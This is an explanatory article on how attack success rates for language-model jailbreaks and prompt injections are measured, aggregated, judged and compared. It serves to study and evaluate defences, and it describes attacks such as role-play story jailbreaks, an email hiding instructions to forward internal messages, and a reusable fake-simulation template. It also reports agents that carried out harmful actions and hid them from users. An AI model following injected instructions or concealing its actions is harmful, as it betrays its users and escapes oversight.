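# What attack success rates show about adaptive attackers

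## How red teams produce an attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacks on an AI system that achieve their aim in a test. The systems discussed here run on large language models, which answer questions, write code and increasingly work as agents that read mail, browse the web and run commands for a user. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, and many add filters, which are separate programs that scan the model's inputs and outputs. Red teaming tests these protections by attacking them with permission. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. A red team may consist of hired specialists, volunteers in a competition or other AI models. It can report an ASR if it counts how many attacks it tried and how many worked.

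### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most of the published percentages concern one of two kinds of attack, and the attacker and the victim differ between them.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a bakery sets up its customer chatbot never to give out recipes. A customer asks how to make the walnut loaf, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks for a story in which a baker teaches an apprentice to make the loaf, and the chatbot includes the recipe in the dialogue. The attacker is the user, and the victim is the bakery, which takes no part in the conversation. In the cases that worry AI developers, the user wants help with a weapon or with breaking into a network, and the victims are people with no connection to the chatbot.

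In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them and harm its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent also reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

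Before testing for either, a red team needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants and knows, what they can access, and what resources they have. For the bakery, it might describe a customer who wants a recipe, cannot see the chatbot's instructions, uses the ordinary chat window and gives up after five tries. An attacker with more patience or knowledge would probably achieve a higher success rate against the same chatbot. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive. The attacking program had trained on the same scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually does not know the target's set-up and is more likely to be detected with each further try. Such a test puts the system under heavy stress, and its result does not predict how many users will lose data.

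### One figure from start to finish

Say the bakery has 20 secret recipes and hires a red team to find out how safe they are.

The team starts by choosing goals. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, and here there are 20, one for each recipe. Real tests vary greatly in size. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Anthropic models, used 7,826 goals across ten categories of harm. A large number of goals does not make up for choosing them badly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 prompts that an earlier study had classed as harmful and found a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on forbidden political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Answering an acceptable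 question still raises the success rate. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, recommends writing a specification before the test that sets out the attack categories, a minimum number of items in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring criteria.

The red team then attacks the system. An attempt is one attack input together with the response or action that follows. The bakery's red team makes five attempts at each recipe, 100 in all. People can write the inputs by hand, or an attacking model can generate them. The toolkit in the 7,826-goal study runs an attacker model against the target, scores the replies and logs every attempt. A team can also reuse attacks that worked elsewhere. For its browser test, Anthropic generated attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. Reusing a list of attacks in this way is different from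 adapting attacks to the system being tested.

The team then runs the attacks, and it has to specify exactly which system it is testing. The bakery's chatbot consists of a model, a set of instructions and a filter, and a change to any of them could change the result. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, some requests set off a classifier (a filter that is itself a trained model), which passed the session to an older Claude model. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Most of the failures recorded for Fable 5.1 therefore came from attempts in which another model had taken over.

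A person, a rule or a model then judges which attempts worked. In the bakery example, a simple rule can count an attempt as successful if the reply contains every ingredient in the right quantity. Anthropic's browser test also used a mechanical check, in which a program inside the test environment determined whether the injection had succeeded. Such a rule is harder to write for an open-ended goal like "useful advice on fraud", and most jailbreak studies involve goals of this kind.

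The table gives invented results for the bakery, with the five attempts at each recipe in order. B means the filter blocked the attempt, R means the model refused, N means the model answered without giving the real recipe (for instance, it made one up), and S means the attack succeeded.

| Goal | Attempts 1–5 | Goal | Attempts 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B R B B | 11 | B B B R B |
| 2 | R B B R B | 12 | **S** N **S** R **S** |
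| 3 | B R **S** B N | 13 | N R B B R |
| 4 | B B B B B | 14 | B B R B N |
| 5 | R R B N B | 15 | B B R **S** B |
| 6 | B R B B R | 16 | R N B R B |
| 7 | **S S S S S** | 17 | B B B B R |
| 8 | R B B N **S** | 18 | R B N R B |
| 9 | B B N B R | 19 | R B **S** B R |
| 10 | R B R B B | 20 | R B R N R |

The last step is to calculate the rate. The judge counted 12 successes in 100 attempts, so the ASR by attempts is 12%. Those successes came from six of the 20 recipes, so the ASR by goals is 30%. Both figures are correct, and a report could call either one the ASR. Real results show the same gap. In the browser test, Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. The 29 successes were 2.64% of the 1,100 attempts, but they came from ten scenarios, or about 9%. Anthropic reports both figures. Many publications give only one and don't always say whether it is by attempts or by goals.

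### Block rates and false alarms

Some reports instead give the block rate, which is the share of attack attempts that a safeguard stopped or the model refused. In the bakery's test, the filter blocked 50 attempts and the model refused 28 more, so the block rate is 78%.

The filter and the model's own refusals blocked 78 of the 100 attempts, but only 12 of the remaining 22 succeeded, for an ASR of 12%. In the other ten, the chatbot answered with something other than the recipe. The block rate equals one minus the ASR only when every attempt that gets through also succeeds. With agents, the two can differ even more, since an agent may read an injected instruction and carry on with its task without refusing anything.

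Block rates can also mislead when they count only the attempts a filter stops. Anthropic, for example, publishes block rates for its cybersecurity classifiers separately from the model's refusal rates. In the bakery example, the filter's block rate would be 50%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocked attempts the model would have refused anyway. To find out, the red team could switch the filter off and repeat those 50 attempts. Suppose the model refuses 45 of them and gives away the recipe in five. The ASR by attempts then rises from 12% to 17%, so the filter stopped half of all attempts but lowered the ASR by five percentage points.

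The overlap can also hide a weakness in one layer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using a set of requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that every variant with the full production safeguards refused every request, while an early variant with the system-level classifiers turned off rarely refused. Testers with access only to the production version would have seen a perfect score and could not have known that one of the two layers was almost absent. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

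A chatbot can reach a 100% block rate by refusing every message, but it would then be useless. A block rate therefore needs a false-alarm rate beside it, which is the share of harmless requests that the system stops or refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the pair to the two figures that any medical test needs, the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears.

Suppose the bakery's red team also sends 50 ordinary questions about opening hours and allergens, and the chatbot turns away two of them. This 4% false-alarm rate can affect more messages than the 78% block rate, because the chatbot receives far more ordinary questions than attacks. If it receives 10,000 ordinary questions and ten attacks a week, it will stop about eight attacks and turn away about 400 ordinary questions.

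Published results show a trade-off between refusing malicious requests and helping with permitted ones. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each ten times. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. Which is better depends on how much harm comes from refusing a legitimate programmer compared with assisting an attacker, which the test doesn't measure. In a separate test of single questions, the standing instructions in Anthropic's consumer app raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but also raised its refusals of benign requests from zero to 0.34%. Those benign requests were all on sensitive subjects, so the refusal rate for everyday traffic is probably lower.

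### Finding failures and measuring a rate

Much red teaming is done to find out whether something can go wrong, and how, rather than to produce a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof", because one verified failure shows that the failure is possible, however many attempts came before it. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly distinguishes unstructured red teaming, in which testers follow their own ideas, from structured red teaming, in which they work through assigned categories with a common scoring guide. Unstructured red teaming is better at finding unexpected failures, but structured red teaming is nearly essential for a rate that others can interpret, since otherwise nobody knows what the attempts were a sample of.

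The attack success rate also depends on how a team divides its hours. Fifty testers with an hour each will cover many types of attack, while five experts with ten hours each will cover few but may build attacks that the larger group would never reach. Both teams work fifty hours in total, but there is no reason to expect the same success rate from them.

Some red-team results can't be usefully expressed as a success rate. In outside testing of Fable 5.1, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Dividing that by the number of requests gives about 0.17%, but this figure means very little because the requests were steps in a search that people steered by hand, not separate tries. The useful finding was that the testers had split the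 task into pieces that Anthropic permits individually in ten of the 11 cases, and that Fable 5.1 alone produced a working attack in none of the 11.

Whether such a case counts as a failure depends on the criterion, and people often argue about this after an example has been found. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that this was no real jailbreak. A red team that measures a rate has to decide what counts as a failure before it starts, because its judge needs a criterion to apply.

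### Where the figures appear

System cards are the most visible source of ASRs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static jailbreak tests, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Research papers that introduce a new attack, defence or benchmark nearly always report an ASR. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with the security firm Gray Swan and several developers on a prompt injection benchmark. The version Anthropic reports on contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from entries to its public competitions.

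Researchers mostly cite attack success rates to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix has helped, or that a new attack beats the old ones. VentureBeat, writing for companies that buy AI systems, treated Anthropic's separate rates for coding and for graphical interfaces as a guide to where a business runs the most risk. General readers usually learn about these results from headlines. The Decoder, for example, reported a rate of zero over 129 browser scenarios under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

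## Attempts, goals and the quantity being estimated

People who cite an attack success rate seldom care about the particular attempts behind it. The bakery's owner wants to know how the chatbot will hold up against customers the red team never met, and the 12% from the test matters only as evidence of that. Statisticians call the measured figure an estimate and the quantity it is meant to approximate an estimand. The term "estimand" is common in medicine, where training material from PMDA, Japan's medicines regulator, defines it as "what is to be estimated".

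A reader can compare two rates only if both estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. These figures describe the people in the trial. Expecting the treatment to help other patients requires an inference, and calling it superior also requires a judgment that three-year survival is the right measure, rather than side effects or cost. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the new treatment could look better just because fewer people die in two years than in three. Enrolling more patients would not fix that. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak studies often make a similar mistake, though medical researchers would be unlikely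 to make this one.

### Four choices behind a rate

In their framework, what an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on the success criteria, the goals, the conditions on the attacker and the rule for combining attempts into a rate.

The success criteria define which responses count as successes. They have to be both precise and relevant to safety. In the paper's example, a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe would be clear but would have nothing to do with safety. During the test, a judge applies the criteria and makes some errors.

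The goals in a test are a sample of the things an attacker might want. The bakery's red team gave its 20 recipes equal weight, though most thieves may want only the walnut loaf. The choice of goals matters a great deal when a report compares categories of harm. Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests about adult content and 10% of those involving hate speech. It may be weaker on adult content, or the person who wrote the requests may have made them easier in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a novice exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They accept the comparison if both sets of requests reflect what users really ask, because the two rates then measure how often the system misbehaves in each area in ordinary use.

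The conditions are the limits that the threat model places on the attacker. Building an attack on the target system itself is easier than building it on another model and hoping that it also works on the target. The success rate also depends on whether researchers score an attack on the requests they used to tune it, since it may do worse on new ones.

The aggregation rule turns the outcomes of single attempts into a percentage, and the bakery's results show how much that percentage depends on the rule. Suppose the red team tried the same five scripts in the same order on every recipe, so that each column of attempts in the earlier table belongs to one script. The same 100 attempts then give two more rates besides the earlier 12% and 30%.

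| What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Recipes obtained with the first script alone | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 12 of 100, or 12% |
| Recipes obtained with the best single script, the third | 4 of 20, or 20% |
| Recipes obtained with any of the five scripts | 6 of 20, or 30% |

ASR@k is the share of goals achieved at least once in *k* attempts, so the bakery's 30% is an ASR@5, and ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. The difference between the best single script and all scripts together can be large in real tests too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the two for attacks with adjustable settings and found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points across two families of attack and three models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that two studies used "Top-1" differently, one for success with any of several attacks and the other for the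 single attack with the best overall record.

For a goal *P* drawn at random from the collection of goals, let *s*(*R*, *P*) equal 1 if response *R* meets the success criteria for that goal and 0 otherwise. The single-attempt estimand is the probability that *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1. The estimand for *k* attempts is the probability that *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1 for at least one of *k* responses. The ASR is the success rate measured in a test, which replaces the collection of goals with a finite list and the criteria with a judge.

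### When a comparison holds

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of ASRs is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two estimands and that the comparison bears on the claim at hand. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this requirement. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the estimand it is meant to measure. A test fails this requirement if its list of "harmful" requests includes requests for dating app tips, or if its judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

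Running the same test on both systems is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on the attacks in a benchmark, the new model's score no longer measures how well it would handle attacks it has not seen, even though the old model took the same test. To compare toxic speech in English and French, researchers need one definition of toxic speech but different test material for each language.

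In an earlier workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argued that ASRs generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper allows comparisons that meet both requirements. This position seems more useful, since developers have to decide whether a new safeguard is better than the old one.

### One output against the best of 392

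The paper's main case is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model that is now several generations old. The model's age doesn't matter much here, because the error lies in the comparison.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string step by step, using calculations on the model's internals. Huang and colleagues ran it for 500 steps on each request, generated one output with the final string, and had a trained classifier judge it. The attack success rate was 31%.

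Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and alters how the model picks its words. A language model writes by choosing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one, and other settings shorten the list. The same request can therefore get a refusal the first time and an answer the next. For each request, Huang and colleagues generated eight outputs with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 outputs in total. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising output and judged only that one with the classifier. The ASR was 89%, and they concluded that their method was more effective.

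In effect, the study compared an ASR@1 with an ASR@392. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 tries, drawn from the 500 strings it passes through on the way to its final one.

Even that would not make the two attacks fully equal. GCG needs access to the model's internals and a good deal of computing for each string, whereas Generation Exploitation needs only control of the settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that attacks compared on equal numbers of responses can still differ greatly in the access and computing they need. The 89% is a valid estimate of how many of these requests would yield to someone willing to generate 392 outputs and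 able to pick out the best, but it measures a different quantity from the 31%, so the two cannot be compared.

### What plain repetition achieves

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiments to see how much of the gain came from the settings and how much from the number of tries. Using the same 100 requests and the same model, they generated 49 outputs per request at each of the 49 combinations of settings. They also added two higher temperatures. ASR@1 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose steadily with temperature.

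ASR@1 can stay flat while the ASR over many attempts climbs. For example, a bakery chatbot that always gives away four of its 20 recipes and never gives away the other 16 would have an ASR@1 and an ASR@5 of 20%, because asking again changes nothing. A chatbot that gives away each of its 20 recipes one time in five would also have an ASR@1 of 20%, but its ASR@5 would be about 67%. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but fewer had practically no chance, and a small chance is enough when the attacker gets 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the high ASRs came from combining varied outputs with many attempts and counting only the best, and that the settings did not weaken the model's defences as such.

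This makes many published gains look doubtful. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, and compared them with a baseline of sending each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unmodified, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR@50 of 83%, higher than most of the jailbreaks.

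The 83% needs careful interpretation because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, although they expect the two judges to mostly agree. The temperature was also twice the highest that Huang and colleagues had tried, and some of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with. The result is good evidence that a single-attempt baseline is too weak for a 50-attempt attack, but it doesn't reliably measure how much real harm anyone could get from the model.

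A later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues removes part of the doubt. They used the same model with 50 requests from another dataset, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running models. When they sent each request once, none of their three automated judges counted any success. When they sent each request 100 times, the ASR was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judge. They also read the outputs themselves and, by informal standards, estimated the ASR at about 42%. So repetition works at ordinary settings and under a fairly strict judge, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

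Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On another older model, Vicuna 7B, they compared a method that wraps the request in a layered story with one that keeps rewording it. The story method got one response per request and scored 32%, while rewording got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When they gave the story method five responses and rewording only one such search, the story method rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The change also left rewording with fewer starting points, so the number of responses alone can't explain the drop, and they did not repeat the runs to see how much the figures vary. Still, either comparison on its own would make the ranking look more settled than it is.

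### One competition, several rates

The same difficulty arises when people attack agents like those in use today. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's public prompt injection competitions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The scenarios involved coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and agents that use tools such as email or smart-home controls. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, a pooled rate of about 3.2% per attempt. By model, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

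The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model, so the success rate by model is 100%. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a similar pair of figures for an earlier Gray Swan competition, with a success rate of 100% and one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. The 100% is evidently the share of agents, and the 4% the share of chats.

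A count by scenario falls in between. The final results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four that the organisers had used in a pilot round. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. The table compares these figures with three other rates for the same two models.

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
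| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% | 100% |
| Successful attacks from the competition that worked in a rerun | 2.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 does better than Gemini on every measure, but the size of the gap varies. Gemini's attack success rate is 17 times as high per attempt and about three times as high per scenario. The gap also depends on the success criterion, which counts only hidden harmful actions. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action in about a quarter of the cases where it took one, and Gemini in about half. If any harmful action counted, hidden or not, the per-attempt gap would shrink from 17-fold to about eightfold.

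None of these figures is the chance that an attacker will succeed against a deployed agent. The per-attempt rate depends on what the participants chose to try, and about 50 of them accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Participants could also reuse attacks that worked. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. The per-scenario share depends on how long people kept trying. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and Gemini about 19,600, an average of about 320 and 530 per scenario. Dziemian reports that successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end, so attackers would probably have succeeded in more scenarios if the competition had run longer.

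The mix of goals also differed between models. Three models could not process images and so were left out of the computer-use scenarios. Gemini was weakest in those scenarios, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.9% for tool use. Gemini's overall attack success rate would have been lower if participants had spent less time on computer use.

For the rerun, Gray Swan tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Only 44 had originally worked against Claude Opus 4.5, so most of the set came from models that were easier to break. The 44 were unusually potent and succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. CAISI notes that attacks developed on weaker models did not carry over to stronger ones in the same way. A set with more attacks from strong models would therefore have given higher success rates for the same systems.

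Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse against a different selection of attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, on which the attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The 4.7% is about nine times the competition's single-attempt rate of 0.5% for the same model. The benchmark used strong attacks, whereas the competition counted every idea that failed.

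Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious, because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside inputs a day. The concern is reasonable, but the rate applies to attacks, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. Estimating the number of break-ins also requires knowing how many of those inputs carry an injection and how good the injections are.

### What a rate has to state

For a reader to know what an ASR estimates, the report has to state at least these six things:

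- the unit it counts, such as attempts, goals or whole systems
- how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal, and whether one success is enough
- which goals the test includes, and how the team chose and weighted them
- what the attacker can see and change, and whether the attack can respond to earlier results
- which safeguards are on, including filters and standing instructions
- who or what judges success, and by what criterion

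The safeguards and the setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. "Claude Opus 4.6's attack success rate" could mean any of these figures. Reports should also name the judge, because automated judges use different definitions of success and can disagree about the same response, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) explains.

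An attack success rate is easier to interpret alongside a baseline, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring by sending the unmodified requests to the same system, with the same settings and as many attempts as the attack gets. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight openly available models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The models gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time to the plain requests and 18.65% of the time under attack, so the rate without an attack was more than half the rate with one. The report also specifies that the attacker sends a single message and controls nothing else, and that the rate counts responses, which makes clear that it is not comparable with an ASR@50.

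Some of this information is risky to publish. Maple and colleagues withhold their exact attacks, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly so that developers can't train for the test. Outsiders therefore can't check the mix of attacks, although the benchmark's organisers keep the evidence for approved auditors. The six items rarely raise this problem, because a report can state them without printing any attacks. Stated in full, the competition's best result is that Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action and hid it about once in 200 attempts, across about 12,000 attempts at 37 scenarios. There was no fixed number of tries per scenario, outside filters were switched off, and attackers could see the whole conversation. To judge success, a program checked the action and a model scored the reply.

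## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

Judges count some failed attacks as successes and some successful attacks as failures, especially when replies are open-ended, as they are in most jailbreak tests. Suppose the bakery's red team replaces its ingredient check with a rule that counts every reply as a success unless it contains "I can't". The rule will count "That one stays in the family" as a success, which is a false positive. It will also miss a reply that begins "I can't give you the exact recipe, but" and then lists every ingredient, which is a false negative.

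Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues use them to work out the ASR that a test of single attempts will show on average:

expected measured ASR = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

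The first term covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers the failures that it miscounts.

### How judging errors distort a rate

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows the implied error rates.

| | System A | System B |
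|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

On system A, the judge misses real successes more often than it wrongly counts failed attacks as successes. On system B, it does the opposite. The judge's accuracy alone would not show this difference. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

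False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. In 100,000 attempts, the judge counts 90 of the 100 real successes and also counts 999 of the 99,900 failures as successes. The measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and roughly 92% of the counted successes are false. However safe the system becomes, the measured rate will not fall below about 1%, the judge's FPR.

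When the true success rate is high, the judge understates it instead, because there are more real successes to miss and fewer failures to miscount. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any above it.

False positives also accumulate when a goal counts as achieved if any one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts at each of several goals that the system never fulfils. With an FPR of 1%, the chance that the judge marks at least one of the 100 responses as a success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The measured ASR@100 would therefore be about 63%, although the system never failed. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If it keeps misreading the same kind of reply, the mistakes will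 cluster on fewer goals and the measured rate will be lower.

### Audits of automated judges

Published audits suggest that an FPR of 1% is optimistic for many automated judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source program that runs many attacks on a model and reports success rates. Most of its built-in judges apply fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. They then had the language model Grok-4.1 judge the same responses, so that only the judge changed.

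Garak's own judges and Grok-4.1 differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97%. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. In the 22 categories, Garak's judges agreed with the reference 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The built-in rules still did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with a model was not the best choice. The researchers estimated that a category's ASR could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, though an error that large would require every disagreement between Grok-4.1 and the reference to shift the rate the same way.

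The disagreement is well established, but the accuracy figures are less certain. The reference is a language model working from a general definition of success, much like Grok-4.1, and may share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but that human was the paper's first author.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) relies on many more human labels. The researchers ran five attacks on four openly available models and used an automated judge to pick out the responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain requests and 58%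 of another's.

The selection kept only responses that one automated judge had already classified as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the results don't show that judges are near chance on all responses. The sample is a fair test of how much to trust a counted success, but it can't be used to estimate how many real successes judges miss.

The audit also found that judging errors can change which attack looks best. A best-of-N attack, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest ASR in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its counted successes that were real. Voting among several judges did not solve the problem, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes and sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

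### Goals that are not harmful

A test with badly chosen goals can produce a misleading ASR even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose six of the bakery's 20 "secret" recipes are already on its website. A chatbot that gives out only those six has an ASR by goals of 30%, although it has revealed no secrets.

The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, which included the question about dating apps, had a similar problem. Their single-attempt baseline reached 52% on one model, and 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either unsafe models or acceptable questions could explain these rates. Chu and colleagues also concluded that jailbreaks worked especially well on political activities despite OpenAI's ban, with an ASR above 80% on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because most of the requests in that category did not clearly break the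 policy.

The remedy is to check, before the test, that a full answer to each request would break the stated policy. This is different from dropping requests that are hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raised average judge accuracy to 70% by keeping the 41 requests that judges handled best. The resulting success rate is more reliable, but it is weak evidence about subtler harms such as propaganda, which may be harder to judge.

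### Answers that comply but don't help

A model can also comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer. Many judges count this as a success, as did the human labellers in the coin-flip audit, who marked instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon takes expertise, and testing it could be dangerous.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses under a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right but only 45% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

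Jailbreaking a model can make its answers less accurate, a loss called the jailbreak tax. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92% of the model's accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how large it was. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of maths questions that the researchers had reworded to sound criminal, but the model lost up to 26% of its accuracy when jailbroken on these questions. The tax was not lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones.

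Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Most of these jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which weaker models often failed to decipher. The most effective attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% and got past Anthropic's filters 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that had them.

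Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. That seems right for question answering, though the evidence comes from one company's models answering multiple-choice questions. The conclusion may not hold for longer tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average.

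### Reviewing successes and reporting judge errors

The simplest correction is for people to read every response that the judge counted as a success. In the low-rate example, they would read 1,089 responses instead of 100,000, discard the 999 false successes and arrive at a rate of 0.09%, close to the true 0.1%. They would not find the ten successes that the judge missed. To find one of those, they would have to read, on average, nearly 10,000 of the other 98,911 responses.

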